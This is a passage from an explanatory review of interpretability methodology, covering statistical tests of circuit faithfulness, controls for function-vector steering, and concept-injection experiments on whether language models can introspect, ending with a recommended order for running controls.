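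Shi and colleagues also compared the four discovered circuits with 100 random ones. To pass, a circuit had to be shown to be closer to the model's behaviour than at least 90 per cent of random circuits. This is a stronger claim than beating a typical random circuit, and testing it takes more draws. A circuit that beat exactly 90 per cent of random circuits would still beat all 20 in a sample of 20 about 12 per cent of the time, so even that result would not be enough to pass. With 100 draws, a circuit has to beat at least 96.

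The two GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90 per cent of the model's edges, so they were far from arbitrary. But they were larger than necessary, since Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the later-year circuit and about 20 per cent of those in the indirect-object circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

Removing a circuit was a less reliable test. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from a corrupted prompt, knocking out either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model. This did not happen when they used zeros instead.

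Later work has changed both the comparisons and the statistics. Random circuits are now a fairly weak control, since Li and Subramani's circuits easily beat random components but barely beat circuits for other tasks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* extends this style of testing from circuits to probes and other methods, using randomised networks as controls. Neither line of work addresses the problem of researchers checking their results while the experiment is still running.

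### Checking results as they arrive

If a researcher runs 100 prompts, checks the result, and runs more only if it isn't yet significant, each additional check raises the overall probability of a false positive. With ten equally spaced checks and no real effect, the probability that at least one gives p < 0.05 is about 19 per cent.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adapts a statistical tool called a confidence sequence to the problem of how many interventions to run. The researcher first declares which inputs and interventions the claim covers and chooses a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of a behaviour that a patch restores. The researcher then estimates the average score over those inputs and interventions. An ordinary 95 per cent interval is valid for one sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every observation, with at least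 a 95 per cent chance that all the intervals contain the true average, so the researcher can stop at any point, for any reason, and still report a valid interval.

The simplest version divides the permitted error, δ, among all possible sample sizes:

δ_n = 6δ/(π²n²)

half-width after n observations = √(ln(2/δ_n)/(2n))

The values of δ_n add up to δ, so the total chance of error stays below 5 per cent when δ = 0.05. But this makes the interval wider. After 1,000 observations its half-width is 0.095, compared with 0.043 for an interval of the same kind with a fixed sample size.

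Asiaee recovers most of this loss with a version based on betting. For each possible average m, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on whether the next score, Y_t, will be above or below m. After n bets the gambler has

K_n(m) = Π (1 + λ_t(Y_t − m))

where λ_t is the size and direction of bet t, chosen from earlier results. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The researcher can therefore reject any m for which it does. When the scores vary little, wrong values of m lose quickly.

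Asiaee tested this on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small by patching heads from a clean prompt into a corrupted one (denoising). A circuit of 13 heads restored 97.2 per cent of the behaviour on average. Establishing that the true figure was at least 90 per cent took 102 observations with the betting method and 1,875 with the simpler method. But three heads that copy the name into the answer restored 96.4 per cent on their own. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that denoising can overstate the role of late components like these, so a narrow interval around 96.4 per cent doesn't show that those three heads are the whole mechanism.

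The method also lets researchers concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. If an intervention has probability Π(i) under the original plan and q(i) under the new one, researchers weight its score by Π(i)/q(i), which keeps the target average the same. The new plan must always include some sampling from the original one, so that no weight becomes too large. In Asiaee's small comparison, however, ordinary sampling needed the fewest observations at the median, both to confirm a good explanation and to reject a poor one.

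The choice of declared interventions can matter more than the statistics. Asiaee simplified a small digit-recognition network by keeping half of the units in one layer, then swapped units' values between images in both versions. The two versions agreed 99.0 per cent of the time when each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, but only 68.9 per cent of the time when the chance was 50 per cent. Asiaee states that the method estimates the chosen score and cannot show that the score captures the mechanism.

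### Stating what the causal claim assumes

Inferring a mechanism from a well-measured effect requires further assumptions, which economists call identification assumptions. These are the conditions under which the data support one causal conclusion and not another. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers that make causal claims should state them. For activation patching, they list three: the proposed circuit includes every pathway that matters, the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and the output measure reflects the behaviour of interest.

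Under this proposal, a paper's abstract would say whether its claim is causal and how the experiment supports it. The main text would list the assumptions by number and explain why each is plausible. For each core assumption, it would also give a test, an analysis of what happens if the assumption fails, or a finding that would count against it. It would then discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions were false.

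Lin and Liu first audited ten papers, chosen to cover several methods and coded by one person. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some. Three partly tested whether their assumptions could be false, and none did so fully. Five papers treated a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true, and three more did so partially. The other two, which kept the measure separate from the causal claim, both studied how interpretability methods fail.

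Two people then coded 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and publication details. They again recorded no dedicated sections, but an abstract could hardly contain one, so this adds almost nothing to the first result. Between 19 and 26 papers substituted a measure for an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. The coders agreed 57 per cent of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Lin and Liu attribute the disagreement to unclear disclosure in the papers, but it could equally come from the coding rules or from reading only abstracts. The audit documents a gap in ten papers but does not measure how common it is in the field.

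Lin and Liu apply their rule only to papers that use causal language. They give this limit in reply to the objection that interpretability is engineering and a method only has to work, since other papers can describe their results without causal language. They also say that authors would only have to state what their experiments already assume, in whatever framework they prefer, which is their answer to the objection that the field is too young for formal requirements. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar demand but exempts exploratory work, which generates hypotheses instead of testing them.

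The worry that authors will paste in standard paragraphs is harder to dismiss. Lin and Liu want reviewers to tell real disclosure from a formality, but their own coders often disagreed about what counted as disclosure. Stating an assumption also provides no evidence for it. Lin and Liu criticise the original paper on the indirect-object circuit for not stating that the circuit was complete. But Shi and colleagues note that the paper proposed completeness as a criterion and searched for ways the circuit might fail it. Such a search is more useful to a reader than a sentence that assumes completeness, though the sentence would have made clear how much depended on the search.

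## Two research questions where the controls changed the conclusion

Controls narrowed the conclusions drawn from two recent steering results. In both cases, steering clearly changed the model's output. One result had suggested that a steering vector puts a model into the state it would naturally reach on a task, and the other that a model can detect a concept someone has inserted into its activations.

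### A vector that stands for a task

Shih and colleagues, whose state-editing experiment showed a model calculating with an edited value, also studied function vectors. Suppose a prompt pairs ten English words with their Spanish translations, such as "dog" with "perro", and ends with a new English word. A shuffled version pairs the same Spanish words with the wrong English ones, so it no longer demonstrates translation. Inserting the outputs of certain attention heads from unshuffled prompts into a run on the shuffled prompt makes the right answer more likely. The function vector is the average of those outputs over many unshuffled prompts.

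Adding this vector to the activations on a shuffled prompt can make the model translate. One explanation, which Shih and colleagues call the correspondence hypothesis, is that the vector recreates the activation the model would have had on the correct prompt. If so, copying that activation into the same place should also make the model translate. The vector should still work when shortened to the length of the difference between the model's activations on the two prompts.

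They tested both predictions in two small open models. They edited layer 7 of Qwen2.5-7B on a task of putting verbs into the past tense, and layer 8 of Llama-3.1-8B on a task of translating English into Spanish. They had chosen these settings because steering worked well in them on separate data, and then used 64 new prompts for each model. The results are therefore about how steering works when it succeeds, not how often it succeeds.

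The output measure was the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong answer from the same task. Let Δ_i(c) be the change in this margin on prompt i under edit c, and G_i the change under a reference edit. The normalised effect is

E(c) = (average of Δ_i(c)) / (average of G_i)

An edit with no average effect scores 0, and one with the same average effect as the reference scores 1. The score can exceed 1 because the reference is not a maximum. The score is one average divided by another, not an average of per-prompt ratios, so a prompt with a very small G_i doesn't dominate the result.

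In the reference condition, which was the positive control, Shih and colleagues replaced the final token's activation with the one from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer. Both models then preferred the right answer on all 64 prompts. The margin rose by 4.41 in Qwen, which multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 82, and by 2.64 in Llama, which multiplies them by about 14.

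### The natural activation at one layer

| Edit at the chosen layer only | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| The correct prompt's own activation | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |

The one-layer patch was the decisive intervention because the correspondence hypothesis predicts that it will have a large effect, while the rival explanation, that an oversized vector pushes the model towards the answer in some other way, does not. The patch produced less than 2 per cent of the reference effect in both models. The function vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change, and they had almost no effect when scaled down to natural size.

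The two failed predictions are less independent than they look. If effects grow in proportion to the vector's size, shrinking the vector 77-fold in Qwen should reduce its effect from 0.544 to 0.007, which is what Shih and colleagues measured. Llama's result is also compatible with proportional growth. So the vector has no special strength at natural size to lose, and the natural activation has no large effect at this layer for the vector to reproduce.

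One reason may be that the natural state does not exist yet at this depth. The heads whose outputs make up the function vectors are in layers 16 to 18 of Qwen and layer 13 of Llama, assuming the head labels give the layer first. In an ordinary run, their outputs reach the final token well after layers 7 and 8. The experiment shows that the vector does not recreate a natural state at the layer where the researchers added it, but the vector may still resemble a state that the model reaches later. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the state might exist elsewhere, be spread over several activations, or arise in later layers.

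The positive control cannot settle this, because it was almost bound to succeed. It included the last layer, so the model's prediction for the first token of the answer was the one from the correct prompt. The control shows that the measure responds, and it provides a scale, but it doesn't show that a patch at any single earlier layer could work. A better control would patch one layer at a time from layer 7 to the last. By the last layer, the effect must match that of the reference, and the layer where it starts to rise would be the right place to compare the function vector with the natural activation.

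Shih and colleagues tested whether later layers quickly turn the vector into a lasting task state. They added the vector at the usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the model had already converted it into something else, the effect should have survived. In all 14 cases they followed up, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they delayed the subtraction until layers 22 to 24 in Qwen or 18 to 25 in Llama. By then, comparison directions had also begun to affect the answer, so the surviving effect need not come from a task state.

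*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, steering almost surely produces activations that no prompt would produce. This holds for random vectors and for vectors computed as a difference between averages. Even a vector designed to match a natural activation at one token fails to match one at the next. The theorems do not establish how much this mismatch affects later layers, so an experiment is still needed.

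### Comparison directions of equal length

The negative controls were four other directions, each scaled to the length of the function vector.

| Direction added at full length | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector for the task | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| The same prompt's natural change | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural change on other prompts | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Function vector for another task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
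| Random | 0.175 | −0.316 |

In Llama, only the task's own vector worked, but in Qwen a vector for a different task did at least as well, so the effect there was not specific to the past tense. The measure may have contributed to the Qwen result. If the right answer is "walked" and the wrong one is "jumped", anything that makes the model attend more to the word in the question could raise the margin, even without affecting tense. With a wrong answer such as "walking", the margin would measure whether the model prefers the past tense.

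Leaving out any of these controls would have led to a different conclusion:

| Control left out | What the other results would have suggested |
|---|---|
| Patch through all later layers | The one-layer patch may have failed because the measure or the prompts were faulty |
| One-layer patch and natural-size vector | The vector recreates the task state, since it restores 54 and 82 per cent of the reference effect |
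| Directions from other prompts and tasks | The effect is specific to the task in both models, since the random direction did much less |

Specificity and correspondence are separate claims. Llama's vector is specific to its task and still does not recreate the natural activation at that layer.

Shih and colleagues also compared a function vector with the edit from their state-tracking experiment, using the model they had fine-tuned on quaternion multiplication. The function vector produced the intended next state on 64 per cent of new examples, not far below the state edit's 80 per cent. But it was 2.19 times as long as the state edit and had a cosine similarity of only 0.254 with it, so they conclude that the function vector does not write directly to the stored state. The two may overlap more than this conclusion suggests, because the function vector's component along the state edit is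 0.56 times as long as the state edit itself (2.19 × 0.254). Removing that component and repeating the test would show how much of the function vector's success depends on it.

### Inserting a concept and asking about it

The second question is whether a language model can introspect, meaning report on its own internal states. Conversation alone can't answer this, because a model trained on human writing has learned how people describe their thoughts and can imitate those descriptions. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) therefore used concept injection, a method Anthropic first published in October 2025, to create an internal state whose content was known.

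To build a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On injection trials, Lindsey added the vector to the model's activations, starting just before the question and continuing until the end of the answer.

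A trial counted as a success if the answer was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's released models never claimed to detect one, which puts the false-positive rate below about 3 per cent. The 20 per cent may be slightly too high, because Lindsey chose the layer and strength that gave the best results.

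The order of the answer matters because a steered model can identify the concept it is being steered toward by reading its own output. In one trial, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its mental state, and then corrected itself. Lindsey counts such cases as failures.

But the two halves of a success could have separate causes. The injection might make the model more likely to say "yes", and the vector might then push it to say "bread", without any recognition of an internal state. Lindsey tested three versions of this explanation:

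- The model might say "yes" because that gives it an opening to mention the concept. Lindsey changed the prompt so that a model that detected nothing should talk about a concept of its choice, which provides an opening either way. Opus 4.1 still detected injections in 18 per cent of 50 trials.
- The injection might favour "yes" in general. Lindsey asked unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no", and injections did not increase the number of "yes" answers.
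- Any large disturbance might have the same effect. Random vectors had to be as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the usual strength, before the model reported them at all, and then it did so in 9 of 100 trials.

The random vectors are an awkward negative control for the claim that a model can detect an injection, because a random vector is also an injection and "yes" is the right answer. The comparison shows that vectors with a meaning are easier to detect, but the nine reports are not necessarily false alarms.

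### A tendency to say yes

The unrelated questions are a better control, but counting answers can hide a real bias. Suppose an injection multiplies the odds of "yes" by 20 after any question. If the odds were 1 to 100,000 for "Can humans breathe underwater?", they rise to 1 to 5,000, and the experimenter will probably never see a "yes". If they were 1 to 100 for "Do you detect an injected thought?", they rise to 1 to 5, and the model says "yes" 17 per cent of the time. The bias is the same for both questions, yet only the second result looks like detection. (These odds are invented, but a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would often give no false positives in 100 trials.)

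Comparing log-probabilities avoids this problem. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) did so in a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with injections at eight layers and five strengths. Injections raised the score of "Yes" relative to "No" after the question about injected thoughts, but a general shift towards "Yes", which also appeared after the factual questions used as a negative control, explained all of the increase. Asking which of two sentences received the injection also avoids the bias, since a tendency to say "yes" favours neither sentence. The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* uses a similar comparison with factual questions and concludes that current open models fail its conditions for introspection.

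Larger models gave a different result. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They estimated the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at intermediate layers on trials where the model ultimately answered "no". After the question about injected thoughts, injections often raised the ratio of "yes" to "no" 10- to 1,000-fold in the middle layers, before later layers suppressed it. Injections lowered the ratio after factual questions, so a general preference for "yes" cannot explain both changes.

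Lederman and Mahowald then asked stranger questions that resembled the original more closely: whether another model had received an injection, whether the researcher had given the model the feeling of having hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The answer to each should be "no". At many layers, the model reported injections into another model as often as into itself, so a bias specific to this kind of prompt could explain the reports at those layers.

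They therefore concentrated on layers where the question about another model seldom got a "yes". Because they had used that question to choose the layers, only the other two control questions could serve as independent tests there. At layer 30 of Qwen and a high strength, the model claimed to feel hands in 29 per cent of coherent answers and accepted the story about the cow in 16 per cent. It reported an injected thought in 54 per cent of coherent answers at that layer, averaged over strengths. The comparison is rough because the strengths differ, but the control questions seem to reproduce between a third and a half of the effect. At the chosen layers, every control question had a lower rate than the question about injected thoughts.

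Qwen had only 30 trials without an injection, and Llama had 50. Neither model gave a false positive, but with so few trials their true false-positive rates could be as high as about 10 and 6 per cent. The lowest detection rates, around 4 per cent at some layers, are therefore not clearly above the false-positive rate. For Llama, Lederman and Mahowald also kept only the injection strengths at which peak detection reached 25 per cent, which favours high rates.

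### Detecting a change without knowing its content

When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75 per cent of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21 per cent. The other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words with no apparent connection to the injected concept. If the models could partly identify the injected concept, we would expect near misses, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and that correct names come mainly from the steering.

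This explanation predicts that an experimenter can change naming without changing detection much. Lederman and Mahowald tested this by stopping the injection before the model began its answer. Detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept far less often when the injection was at layer 50 or later. Mentions did not change significantly for injections at layers 20 to 40, so the effect of early injections on naming apparently lasts after the injection stops.

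They also put the injected word into the conversation beforehand by changing the model's reply to the explanation of the experiment from "Ok." to, for example, "Bread." In Qwen, this raised correct naming at layer 35 from 6 to 24 per cent, while detection rose by at most 11 percentage points at any layer. The timing of the answers also fits, since wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, while right ones came after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 words at layer 35.

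A criterion that requires both detection and naming can therefore miss models that only detect. The forum post *emergent introspection does not replicate on llama 3 1 405b* reports no successes under such a criterion. Its extra sweep apparently covered layers 70, 90 and 100, but Lederman and Mahowald found the highest rates in the same model at layer 30, with correct naming in 13 per cent of coherent answers. The null result may therefore come from testing the wrong layers, although they are closer than layer 30 to where Lindsey had found the effect in Claude.

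Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that even successful detection may not be introspection. They say a test must require access to internal states that the input does not reveal, and must distinguish a representation of the model's own state from ordinary task processing. They found that models could not reliably tell tampering with their activations from manipulation of their input, which suggests that the models respond to anything unusual rather than to their internal states in particular.

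Two other results are evidence against the broadest version of that explanation. Without an injection, neither of Lederman and Mahowald's models reported an injected thought after the out-of-place "Bread.", even though that text was unusual. And when Lindsey injected a concept while a Claude model was reading an unrelated sentence, the model could both repeat the sentence and name the concept more often than chance, so models don't always confuse injected concepts with text. Singh and colleagues asked models to tell an injection from an equally disruptive change to the input, but neither of these experiments did.

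| Rival explanation | Control | How much it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Injections favour "yes" after any question | Factual questions, measured in log-probabilities | All of the shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but not the shift in the two large open models |
| Injections favour "yes" after questions about strange events | Another model, feeling hands, the cow | As much as the real effect at many layers, and part of it at the best ones |
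| The vector makes the model say the word | No injection during the answer, and analysis of wrong guesses | Much of the naming, but little of the detection |
| The model responds to anything unusual | Manipulated input | Possibly all of the detection in the models Singh and colleagues tested |

### The case for real introspection

The strongest argument for introspection concerns a model's ability to detect an injection rather than name the injected concept. A vector for "bread" has no obvious connection with the idea of having received an injection, so it should not push a model directly towards reporting one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an argument that this makes concept injection the best available test against causal bypassing, in which an edit produces an accurate report by a route that does not pass through the state being reported. The argument depends on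 ruling out a bias towards answering "yes", because that bias could produce an accurate report in the same way.

Some evidence also suggests that ordinary tests underestimate what models can detect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that ablating directions associated with refusal raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false positives rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. *Latent Introspection* (2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and injected concepts only into an earlier part of the conversation, so no steering was active while the model answered. An informative prompt raised detection from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent and false positives by only 0.6 percentage points. A general increase in "yes" answers can't explain these gains, because false positives rose much less than detection. The gains could still involve a bias that appears only after an injection, so the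 experiments also need the control questions.

The untrained models lack a positive control, since nobody has a language model that is known to introspect. Fine-tuning provides something close to one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that Rivera and Africa (2026) trained models to detect steering with up to 95.5 per cent accuracy and to name 71.2 per cent of concepts that were not in the training data, with no false positives. A model can therefore learn both abilities, and a test that such a model fails is too insensitive. This result does not show whether other models acquire these abilities without the training.

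In *LLM Introspection* (4 December 2026), Shiller reviewed a year of this work for Eleos AI and repeated the experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller tested explanations that don't involve introspection and examined how training models to deny having mental states affects their answers. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection and generally undermine the case for it. Shiller still considers the question open, partly because outsiders cannot inspect the most plausible candidates, which belong to the leading AI companies, and argues that researchers with access should now show that their models are different.

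That demand is reasonable. Opus 4.1 passed the unrelated questions when Lindsey counted its answers, but the underlying probabilities could still be biased, and Lindsey's main controls did not include questions as close to the original as the ones about another model or the feeling of hands. Anthropic could run both checks. The open models can't stand in for Claude, because their results differ even from one another. Factual questions removed the effect in an 8-billion-parameter model but not in the two largest.

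How to describe what remains depends partly on how introspection is defined. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) notes that introspection is hard to define even in humans. Lindsey requires a report to be accurate, to depend on the state it describes, to do so by an internal route, and to come from an internal representation of that state, but does not claim to have shown the last directly. Lederman and Mahowald accept unspecific detection as a form of introspection and compare it with a 1977 theory that people detect that something has happened in their minds and then make up an explanation. Singh and colleagues require more than unspecific detection. The claim that some large open models can report an internal disturbance, usually without identifying its content, fits the evidence better than either "models know their own thoughts" or "models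 only say yes".

### Which control to run first

The two cases suggest the following order:

1. **Run a positive control at the same site, with the same measure and an effect of about the expected size.** A control that includes the last layer, like the one for function vectors, checks little more than the measure. If the control fails, repair the experiment before interpreting any null result.
2. **Run the cheap negative controls, such as equally long random directions and unrelated questions.** Record log-probabilities and the size of every edit. If a control has an effect, subtract it and find out what the control shares with the real edit.
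3. **Move the negative controls closer to the claim.** Use another task's vector, or a question that differs only in whether it concerns the model itself. If one of these does as well as the real edit, drop the claim of specificity, as with Qwen's function vector. If it reproduces part of the effect, report the remainder and repeat the comparison at settings that the control did not help to choose.
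4. **Run a decisive intervention against the best surviving rival.** If the claim's prediction fails, keep only the part that the result still supports. When stopping the injection reduced naming but left detection almost unchanged, the claim about detection could stand without the claim about content.

If a decisive intervention takes little compute, as a one-layer patch does, the researcher can run it right after the positive control. If the intervention fails, the researcher may not need the remaining controls for that claim.
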